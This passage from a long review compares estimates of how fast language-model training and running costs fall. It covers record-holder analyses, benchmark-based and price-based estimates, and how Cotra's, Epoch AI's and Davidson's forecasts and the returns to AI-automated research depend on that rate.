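| A | January 2025 | 10 × 10²⁴ |
| B | February 2025 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| C | January 2026 | 1 × 10²⁴ |

A line through A, B and C gives a 5.8-fold reduction in compute a year. If B's compute is unknown, A and C give a 10-fold reduction a year. If A is missing, B and C give 2.7-fold a year. If C hasn't come out yet, A and B give a 4-fold reduction in one month, which compounds to 4¹², or about 17 million-fold, a year.

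A short gap between release dates also magnifies errors in the compute figures. If an estimate is off by a factor of 2, the calculated annual rate is off by a factor of 2 for models released a year apart and by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096, for models released a month apart.

Scher's data contain similar cases. At level 10, the estimated rate is 70-fold a year, but it is based on only three record-setting models. When he removed one model at a time and recalculated the rate from the new record-holders, it ranged from 1.15-fold to about 10 million-fold a year. At level 45, the first model was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, but Scher doesn't believe algorithms improved that much in a week.

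Selecting the models with the least compute also tends to select those whose compute was underestimated. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200-fold a year because the database had incorrect figures for a couple of models. Scher corrected the obvious errors, but smaller ones would also inflate the rate and be harder to spot.

### Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

A reader objected that the high rates came mainly from two models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Their developers are widely thought to have used an enormous amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A later model could match either model with much less compute even if the most efficient developers had made little progress. The reader suggested separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

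Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The estimate at level 45 was still more than 3,000-fold without Grok 3, and estimates at several levels that don't involve either model were 16- to 26-fold. The reader withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but noted that the weighted average had dropped a lot for the removal of so little data. The median summarizes these slopes better because a single extreme level hardly affects it.

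Restricting the data in other ways didn't change the median much either. It was 13-fold with only the most reliable compute figures and about 17-fold with only data from July 2024 onwards. Using every compute figure, regardless of reliability, raised it to 70-fold. Four of the 13 levels then gave rates above 100 million-fold, which shows how badly poor compute figures can distort the estimates.

### Are the newer models really that much better?

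Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and test questions may end up in the training data. Either would make a recent model look as able as an older, larger one when it isn't. Scher acknowledges both as important limitations. His index also includes tests of tool use that nobody was training for two years earlier, so it probably favours recent models. He thinks this is partly justified, because people now use models for such tasks.

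Ho and colleagues checked for tuning by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher in ability on the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This equals only two or three months of progress at the leading edge, but with k at 0.168, it also equals the gain from doubling compute. If only the newer models had this advantage, it would inflate the total measured gain by a factor of 2. The test also can't detect tuning that helps equally on both groups, such as practice at answering exam questions.

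Reasoning models raise a different problem, since some of their cost moves from training to use. The reader argued that training compute is no longer a good measure of what an ability costs. Scher replied that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was. He is mainly concerned with dangerous abilities, for which he thinks the cost of running a model rarely matters. He cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The reader answered that the cost of running a model does matter for the hardest tasks models can usefully do.

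The two Qwen models suggest that reasoning isn't the whole explanation. Before post-training, they already scored similarly on a different set of benchmarks, despite the 11-fold difference in compute. After post-training, the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests. But it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, compared with the older model's 72 billion, so at two operations per parameter it needed roughly a third as much compute to complete the tests.

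### Distilled models and missing ones

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, but Scher kept them in. He argues that a developer trying to match an existing ability can use existing models, so the saving is real for that developer. Public information also often doesn't show which models are distilled. When Ho and colleagues included distilled models, their central estimate fell from 6-fold to 5-fold, so this choice doesn't explain why Scher's rates are higher.

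This affects how to interpret the rates, because a developer can reduce compute this way only if it has access to a stronger model, and companies can restrict that access. Scher states that his figures cover only catch-up progress.

Missing compute figures for closed models could bias the result in either direction. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may have used less compute, but it isn't in the data because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its compute. Starting the line at Grok 3 probably makes the fall look too steep. The reader thought missing models usually have the opposite effect, presumably because some would have set later records for efficiency.

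The lack of weaker models in the data has a clearer effect on the estimates. GPT-4, with an index score of 21.5, is the first model in the data to reach levels 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but its compute is unknown. The trend at level 5 therefore starts with a model far larger than that level required. The rates at all four levels, between 9- and 70-fold, are probably too high, but Scher gave less weight to only three of them.

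The reader also complained more broadly that a method can't be reliable if its results range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher agreed that nobody should have confidence in the exact number, but said that even the lower results were generally above the 3-fold rate he had previously believed was correct.

Scher and the reader disagreed less about the trend than about what the index measures. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The reader predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, but thought the index would overstate real progress. Both thought 3-fold was too low an estimate of the reduction in compute needed to match an existing model. Neither seems to have published a check of these predictions since the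 deadline passed. A fair check would have to use the same version of the index.

### Slower estimates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured ability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI gives their estimate as a 3-fold annual fall in compute, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that they attribute 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithms and the rest to compute. The two figures are consistent, since if software improves 3-fold a year while training compute grows 4-fold, software contributes 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

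*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as guessing in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". He can see results that outsiders can't, but his guess is hard to evaluate without a published method.

In his essay, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models, he estimates that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over five years.

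His overall guess of 10-fold is higher than this example suggests. It includes post-training, which most of the estimates capture only in part, and he warns that the number might change from day to day.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found less change than any of these rates suggest. They used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the near-best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. A curve fitted to earlier models still described later ones on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%. In mathematics, the attainable score kept rising.

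If the compute needed had fallen 10-fold a year for every ability, many later models should have beaten the old curve. The results could still fit with fast progress, because a few exceptionally efficient models could set records without changing the share of models above the curve, and scores near the top of a benchmark have little room to rise. But the results may also mean that much of the recent progress was in mathematics and similar subjects, which would make any single rate for general ability misleading.

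### The estimates side by side

The table includes the earlier perplexity-based estimate for comparison. All intervals are 95% unless it says otherwise.

| Estimate | Period | Measure of ability | Method | Annual factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate | 2012–2023 | Perplexity | Scaling law with time terms | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main approach | 2023–2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | Effect of compute from three Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50, across families |
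| Same data, wider sample | 2023–2025 | Same scale | Effect of compute from all models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Same data, regression | 2023–2025 | Same scale | Compute and date fitted together | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Same data, direct observation | 2023–2025 | Same scale | Lines through record-holders | 10 | 2 to 400, range of results |
| Scher for MIRI | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | Lines through record-holders | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted) | None |
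| Scher's overall guess | 2023–2026 | General ability | Judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Up to 2025 | Length of tasks | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Amodei's guess | 2025 | Not specified | Judgement | 4 | None |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | Early 2026 | General ability | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The newer rows include more kinds of improvement, so their higher rates don't prove that progress has accelerated. In the Rosetta Stone data, the best models gained 0.35 units of ability a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards, which hints at an acceleration. But in simulations without any acceleration, the same procedure falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Faster growth in ability could also come from more compute, so it isn't direct evidence that efficiency improved faster.

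### Updates from 2026

Work published in 2026 mostly reuses these estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), published in June, uses about 6-fold for modern models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance from August, gives 3- to 60-fold. The 60-fold figure is Scher's weighted average for catching up, not an estimate for the leading models. In late November, Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, had no newer estimate of the overall rate.

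In October, Tadepalli combined four published estimates into a central rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Three concern training and cover periods that ended by 2023, and the fourth is based on the prices of using models. He did not include the Rosetta Stone estimates or Scher's, so his lower figure is not evidence that progress has slowed since 2025.

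## Do the falling prices of using models show the same rate?

From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of getting a fixed benchmark score from a language model fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain part of that fall, and the main attempt to exclude them leaves a fall of about 3-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for training compute, based on perplexity, is also about 3-fold a year. The match is partly a coincidence, because prices reflect the compute needed to run a model, which has no strong reason to fall at the same rate as training compute.

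### From operations to dollars

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown compared how quickly training and running image classifiers had become more efficient, counting operations instead of money. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times fewer operations per photograph, a gain that took five years. (The ShuffleNets in their training comparison used only 5.5 times fewer operations per photograph, so the 18-fold figure presumably refers to a smaller version.) EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with 10 times fewer, after three and a half years. These are annual gains of about 1.8 and 1.9 times. Hernandez and Brown gave the halving times as 15 and 13 months, close to their 16 and 17 months for training. Based on only these two comparisons for running models, they suggested that the two kinds of efficiency might improve at similar rates.

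Outsiders can't count operations for most commercial language models, because developers rarely disclose the models' sizes, but they can see what companies charge. METR (2026) defines "expenditure at fixed score" as the least money a model needs to reach a chosen score. The measure is undefined for a model that can't reach the score at any price, so a price series can start only once some model can reach it. Such a series therefore measures catch-up progress.

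The price of answering one question has four parts:

price = tokens × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

Only the first two parts depend on the algorithm. Cheaper or better-used hardware lowers the third, hardware cost, and competition lowers the fourth, markup. Because the parts multiply, dividing the total fall in price by the falls in hardware cost and markup leaves the algorithmic gain.

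### How 5-fold becomes 3-fold

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), whose first author, Hans Gundlach, also led the experiments on LSTMs and transformers, did this division for 2024 and 2025. The team collected old token prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and used the cheapest provider's price for each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, which gave the cost of a run. Epoch AI supplied the token counts and the models' scores. The team had 138 prices for 93 models on the GPQA Diamond science questions, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The third benchmark was the mock AIME in mathematics.

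For each benchmark they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches differences near 0% and 100%. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond, it corresponds to a 5.3-fold (e^1.67) fall in price each year. The main analysis left out any model that an earlier model beat on both score and price, because a buyer would have little reason to choose it.

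To remove the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the fit with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The researchers then adjusted for hardware by assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, which means dividing the factor by which prices fall each year by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

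| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Difference attributed to competition (first row ÷ second) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Remainder, attributed to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% interval for the remainder | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

For GPQA Diamond, dividing 4.6 by 1.43 gives 3.2. The table omits SWE-bench Verified because there were too few open models to fit. With all models included, the price on that benchmark fell 4.7-fold a year, but the interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise in price.

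### What the interval leaves out

The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. The title of the source that Gundlach and colleagues cite for it gives a 30% annual improvement in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and leave remainders of 3.5 and 3.6. But *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a doubling of performance per dollar about every two years for machine learning chips, or 1.41-fold a year, which is almost exactly the adjustment Gundlach and colleagues made. It also notes that hardware support for shorter number formats raised performance per dollar by up to another factor of ten. Counting more of that gain as hardware would shrink the algorithmic part.

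A larger problem is that the remainder includes everything the adjustments miss. Companies have learned to process many users' requests together and keep their chips busier, which lowers the price without reducing the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress as a fall in the operations needed for a task, but with their data they can't separate it from better use of the chips or from any cut in profit margins by the companies that host open models.

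The choice of models matters even more. With every open model included, the remainder on GPQA Diamond is 0.85, which would mean that running models became slightly less efficient. On the mock AIME it is 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models were aiming for something else, such as speed. That may be right, but the filter also biases the result, because it can remove an expensive late model that an earlier one had beaten but always keeps the first models in the data, which have no predecessors. The 3-fold rate describes the models that were the best value, and a buyer who picked an open model at random would have seen much less improvement.

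The rate also varies with the score. Among models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest range. In the range from 40% to 60%, the price dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open ones, so competition probably caused that drop.

### Cheaper tokens, longer answers

Companies charge by the token, and prices per token have at times fallen even faster. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of models that perform like GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI also studied the price per token at equal performance. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarises the result as a fall of more than 10-fold between April 2023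 and March 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues quote the study's annual rates as 10- to 1,000-fold.

They give three reasons why their rates are lower. They started in April 2024 and so missed the first year of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. They also priced whole benchmark runs, which matters because reasoning models write much more. Suppose the price per million tokens falls from $10 to $2 while the typical answer grows from 1,000 tokens to 10,000. The price per token has fallen 5-fold, but an answer now costs 2 cents instead of 1.

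Token prices can also rise while the cost of getting the same result falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that each got about 27% on FrontierMath's mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at a high effort setting used about 43 million output tokens. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at a low setting used about 5 million, and the run cost roughly a third as much. Since GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens, each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

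The price of a completed task is the better guide to algorithmic efficiency, because longer answers take more operations. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the top-scoring model of the day through a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

### A 13-fold fall, or 1.7-fold

In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a longer series for the price of completed tasks. They took the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and counted the tokens it used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, gives the average fall since 2023 as 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 answered 81.25% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 per question.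 Figures for years before 2023 are extrapolations, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes.

The price fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by an average of 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year). Two years later, the average fall was 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year). Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until others catch up, but they didn't test this. If they are right, much of the early fall came from shrinking profit margins. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also makes the point that the cost of producing the ability need not be falling as fast as its price.

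Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall using the methods of official price statistics. Statistical agencies usually follow the price of the same product from month to month. This works badly for AI, where companies seldom cut the price of an old model but often release a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore estimated each model's ability from 64 benchmarks and tracked the price per token at constant ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). Tracking individual models instead gives a fall of only 7% a year.

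The 1.7-fold and 13-fold estimates probably differ mostly because the studies measure different things. Emberson and Roodman estimate prices for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, which few real buyers do. Zhu averages across the models on sale and weights them equally, regardless of use. In a check on 56 models in 2025, using a different statistical method, Zhu found that weighting models by use increased the estimated price fall from about 7-fold to 21-fold a year.

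Zhu's first version also reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling. The revised version withdraws that claim. Artificial Analysis had measured the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. Three versions of the per-task index differ even on whether the price rose or fell, and all three are consistent with no change.

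Zhu found signs that some models had trained on the questions in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the distances between their ability scores, which a price index depends on. The estimated annual fall in prices ranged from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold, depending on which benchmarks Zhu kept and how the analysis handled errors in measured ability. Estimates of training efficiency that place all models on one scale of ability could have the same weakness, even if their rankings are stable.

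### Smaller models of the same ability

Model size offers a price-independent measure of the compute needed to run a model. In 2025, Xiao, Cai and colleagues proposed a "densing law" in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to which the number of parameters needed for a fixed level of performance falls exponentially. By one count, the size needed to pass a given threshold fell 142-fold in two years, or about 12-fold a year. Operations per token are proportional to the number of parameters, so they would fall just as fast.

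Training compute may fall much less. If a new model has 12 times fewer parameters but learns from four times as much text, training it takes only three times less compute. Parameter counts also don't reflect the length of answers, and they are ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

### Why both figures come out at three

If developers kept Chinchilla's balance between parameters and training text, training compute and running costs shouldn't fall at the same rate, because a model's size would grow with the square root of its training compute. A 3-fold fall in training compute would make both the model's size and its running cost per token only 1.7 times smaller. A 3-fold fall in running costs would correspond to a 9-fold fall in training compute. Developers don't keep this balance in practice, so the calculation can't convert one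 rate into the other, but it shows that matching figures aren't evidence that both methods are right.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes accepts the 3-fold fall in the cost of running models and proposes distillation as its main cause. If he is right, running costs could keep falling even if training the largest models became no more efficient.

The match also depends on which figures one compares. The 3-fold training rate covers 2012 to 2023, but most training estimates for the years of the price data are higher, up to 60-fold a year. The price-based interval of roughly 1.4 to 8 is wide enough to include several of the lower of these estimates. Both kinds of estimate also rely heavily on benchmark scores, often from Epoch AI, and would overstate progress if developers tuned newer models to the tests.

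Prices do provide independent evidence for a narrower claim, that running models at a given level of ability has become more efficient. The price of reaching a fixed score fell several times faster than the price of computing, even for open models that many companies compete to sell. Better chips alone can't explain that, so some mix of better models and better use of the hardware must have contributed. This evidence doesn't depend on an assumed scaling law or on guesses about how much compute a company used in training, which is the most uncertain input to many recent training estimates.

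## How do forecasts of AI progress use these estimates?

Many forecasters guess how much compute some future AI system would take to train, then use a rate of algorithmic progress to turn that guess into a date. A faster rate gives an earlier date. The rate also matters for the more contested question of whether AI progress would speed itself up once AI systems did most AI research.

### Cotra's halving time

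In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method compares two amounts of compute for each future year:

compute needed = compute needed with 2020 methods ÷ efficiency gain since 2020

compute affordable = spending on one training run × operations per dollar

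The forecast date is the year when affordable compute reaches the amount needed. Nobody knows how much is needed, so Cotra averaged over several guesses drawn from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. With 2020 methods, the guesses ranged from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Her main source for the efficiency gain was Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. She assumed slower halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the guess, equivalent to gains of 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. She reasoned that large groups of researchers had worked directly on image classification, a narrow problem with a clear score. No transformative model existed for researchers to work on, so its efficiency would improve only as a side effect of other work. Progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She capped the total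 gain at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, and said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argued that Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress did the most to push her dates too far back. He puts her assumption at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later measured 200% (3-fold). Citing a comparison by John Crox, he says that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, when Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. Algorithmic progress accounts for most of that difference. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model gave 2043, and it gave 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's figures.

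Alexander attributes the gap between Cotra's rate and 3-fold a year to her source, because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target. Erdil and Besiroglu's results suggest that the easy target explains little of the gap. Cotra also lowered the source's rate from 1.7-fold to 1.3-fold a year, which accounts for about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

The criticism also depends on the 3-fold estimate, which isn't settled. Whitfill's first-pass correction would lower it to 1.12-fold a year, slower than Cotra assumed. If 3-fold is right, efficiency would reach her caps between 4 and 11 years after 2020, so a corrected forecast would need new caps as well as a new rate. Nobody has measured where those caps should be.

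### From a rate to a date

Suppose a future system needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If physical compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, the wait is

years = log(1,000,000) / log(g × a)

The table compares growth in physical compute of 4-fold a year, roughly the recent rate, with no growth at all.

| Annual factor for efficiency | Years if physical compute grows 4-fold a year | Years if physical compute stays flat |
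|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8.4 | 53 |
| 1.7 | 7.2 | 26 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6 |

While physical compute grows quickly, raising the assumed annual gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1.3-fold to 3-fold brings the date forward by less than three years. Once spending can't rise any further, the same change brings it forward by four decades. Cotra's date was very sensitive to this rate because her forecast covered a gap much larger than a million-fold, over a period in which growth in spending had to slow down.

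The last row may be too optimistic, because the estimates of 10-fold a year are largely catch-up rates and the forecast concerns new abilities.

### The Direct Approach model

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast with the same structure, based on what it called the Direct Approach. Its researchers used the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues to estimate how much training compute a model would need before an expert judge could no longer tell its writing from a human's over the length of a scientific paper.

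The efficiency rate has three parts:

- The baseline is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image classifiers, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5-fold).
- A multiplier adjusts for transfer to other domains, since methods for transformative AI may improve faster or slower than methods for vision. Its distribution comes from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff.
- A limit on the total gain makes progress level off eventually. It also comes from a staff poll.

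The appendix gives the multiplier a median of about 0.66, so the staff expected slower progress than in vision, as Cotra had. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.66 gives 0.27 orders of magnitude, or about 1.8-fold a year. But the appendix draws the baseline from a distribution with a mean of 0.55, which gives about 2.3-fold a year with the same multiplier. The 0.55 matches the result of an older staff poll that the vision estimate had replaced, so perhaps nobody updated the appendix.

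With the default settings, the model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with an 80% range of 2025 to 2084. Its efficiency rate wasn't dramatically faster than Cotra's, so the much earlier median must come mainly from the other inputs. Epoch AI said the results illustrate what extrapolation implies and don't represent its researchers' overall view.

### When AI does the research

Cotra and Epoch AI both took the pace of algorithmic progress as an input. In his takeoff model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson made it depend on research, with AI doing a growing share of that research as it improves. His central assumption was that AI able to do all jobs would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them.

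At a steady 3.6-fold a year, effective compute takes about seven years to grow 10,000-fold. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted that this growth would take only about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The predicted time is shorter because useful AI attracts more investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms.

If chips and human staff stayed fixed and only software improved, the outcome would depend on the returns to software research, usually written r. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, if efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

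To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and takes 12 months to double the cumulative research effort. The next doubling requires twice as much research. If r is 1.5, the same chips now do 2.8 times as much research a month, so the next doubling takes 8.5 months and the one after that takes 6. If r is 0.7, the chips do only 1.6 times as much, so the next two doublings take 14.8 and 18 months. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. Researchers call the accelerating case, where r is above 1, a software intelligence explosion. In that case the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, so it must stop applying at some point.

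Researchers estimate r by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency by the yearly growth of research effort, both in natural logarithms. The table uses two growth rates for research effort from Tadepalli's paper. One is based only on staff at leading companies, and the other also includes the compute those companies use for experiments.

| Annual factor for efficiency | r if research effort grows 2.4-fold a year (staff only) | r if it grows 3.2-fold a year (staff and experiments) |
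|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Replacing 3-fold with 10-fold a year multiplies r by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, whatever the growth in research effort. Daniel Eth and Davidson had already objected that estimates based on 3-fold were too cautious. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho agrees and says a 10-fold rate should raise r "several-fold", which is more than the formula gives. He is also unsure what the rate was before post-training became important. If the 10-fold rate is recent, it has to be divided by the recent growth in research effort, which was also fast.

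Published central estimates of r include 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Nearly all their ranges include 1.

### The objection from scale

All these calculations attribute the whole improvement in efficiency to research effort. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, part of the improvement came from larger training runs instead. During a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so training runs could hardly grow, and that part of the improvement would stop. For this reason, Ho thinks the published estimates of r may be far too high.

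*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quantifies the objection with a hypothetical case in which algorithmic progress runs half as fast when training compute is constant. In that case, r would halve. With the staff-only figures above, r would fall from 1.3 to about 0.6 at the published rate of 3-fold efficiency gains a year, and acceleration would fail. At the published rate of 10-fold a year, r would fall from 2.7 to about 1.3, and acceleration would continue. In the extreme case, only the scale-independent gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified would remain. Those gains were 2.6-fold over 11 years, which implies an r of about 0.1.

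One reply is that AI systems doing research might find methods that help a lot without larger training runs, either through many small gains or through a few designs that use existing compute much better. Ho doubts that this is easy, because if it were, people would probably have found such methods already, but he can't rule it out for AI systems far more capable than people.

Another reply is that better data caused much of the recent progress and may depend less on scale. A company might keep improving its models by building better practice tasks. But developers have so far improved data largely by selecting good human text and paying experts, and that source runs out once AI surpasses the experts. Forethought expects this to slow every step by about the same proportion. In the example with an r of 1.5, steps of 12, 8.5 and 6 months might become 18, 13 and 9, and progress would still accelerate.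 This reply works only if the slowdown doesn't keep growing, which Forethought argues but has not measured.

The compute needed to test ideas also limits algorithmic progress. Some methods look good in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers need to test them in large experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so a slowdown in compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software-only explosion.

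The evidence on whether researchers can make up for a lack of experiment compute is contradictory. Tadepalli cites work by Whitfill and Wu, who found that labour and compute could easily substitute for each other when they counted all research compute, but could not do so at all when they counted only experiments at the largest scale.

Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before he looked into scale dependence. He still sees about a 15% chance of a software gain of five orders of magnitude within a year.

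### Two conditions instead of one

In October 2026 Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, argued that progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both capability and efficiency exceed 1, two requirements that a single r does not separate. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more tasks, with no increase in the supply of AI labour.

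To estimate returns for capability, Tadepalli used the growth in METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths, counting only the 46% of that growth attributed to software. He got 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, he divided the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 in natural logarithms (2.5-fold a year), by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and got returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

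He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

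Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on which efficiency estimates go into the average. He gave half the weight to the 3.2-fold annual rate based on prices and a sixth each to the estimates for perplexity, image classifiers and scale-independent gains. Without the scale-independent estimate, which is far lower than the rest, the efficiency returns would rise from 1.07 to about 1.26.

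He favours prices because the feedback loop depends on how cheaply a company can run AI researchers, and training efficiency is only an indirect measure of that. His model omits the compute used for training and experiments, so it doesn't test the objection from scale.

### How much compute do discoveries take?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it. The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Nine of the innovations took a negligible amount, often because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without a full training run. Among the others, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38).

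About half of the innovations would still have been possible if each project had been limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although they could become more effective as innovations require more compute. If this trend continued, the median innovation that needs substantial compute would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

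These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and discoveries that companies kept secret. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the efficiency gain.

His result doesn't refute the objection from scale, because an idea discovered with little compute, like the transformer, may still need large training runs to show most of its value.

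### What happens to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP?

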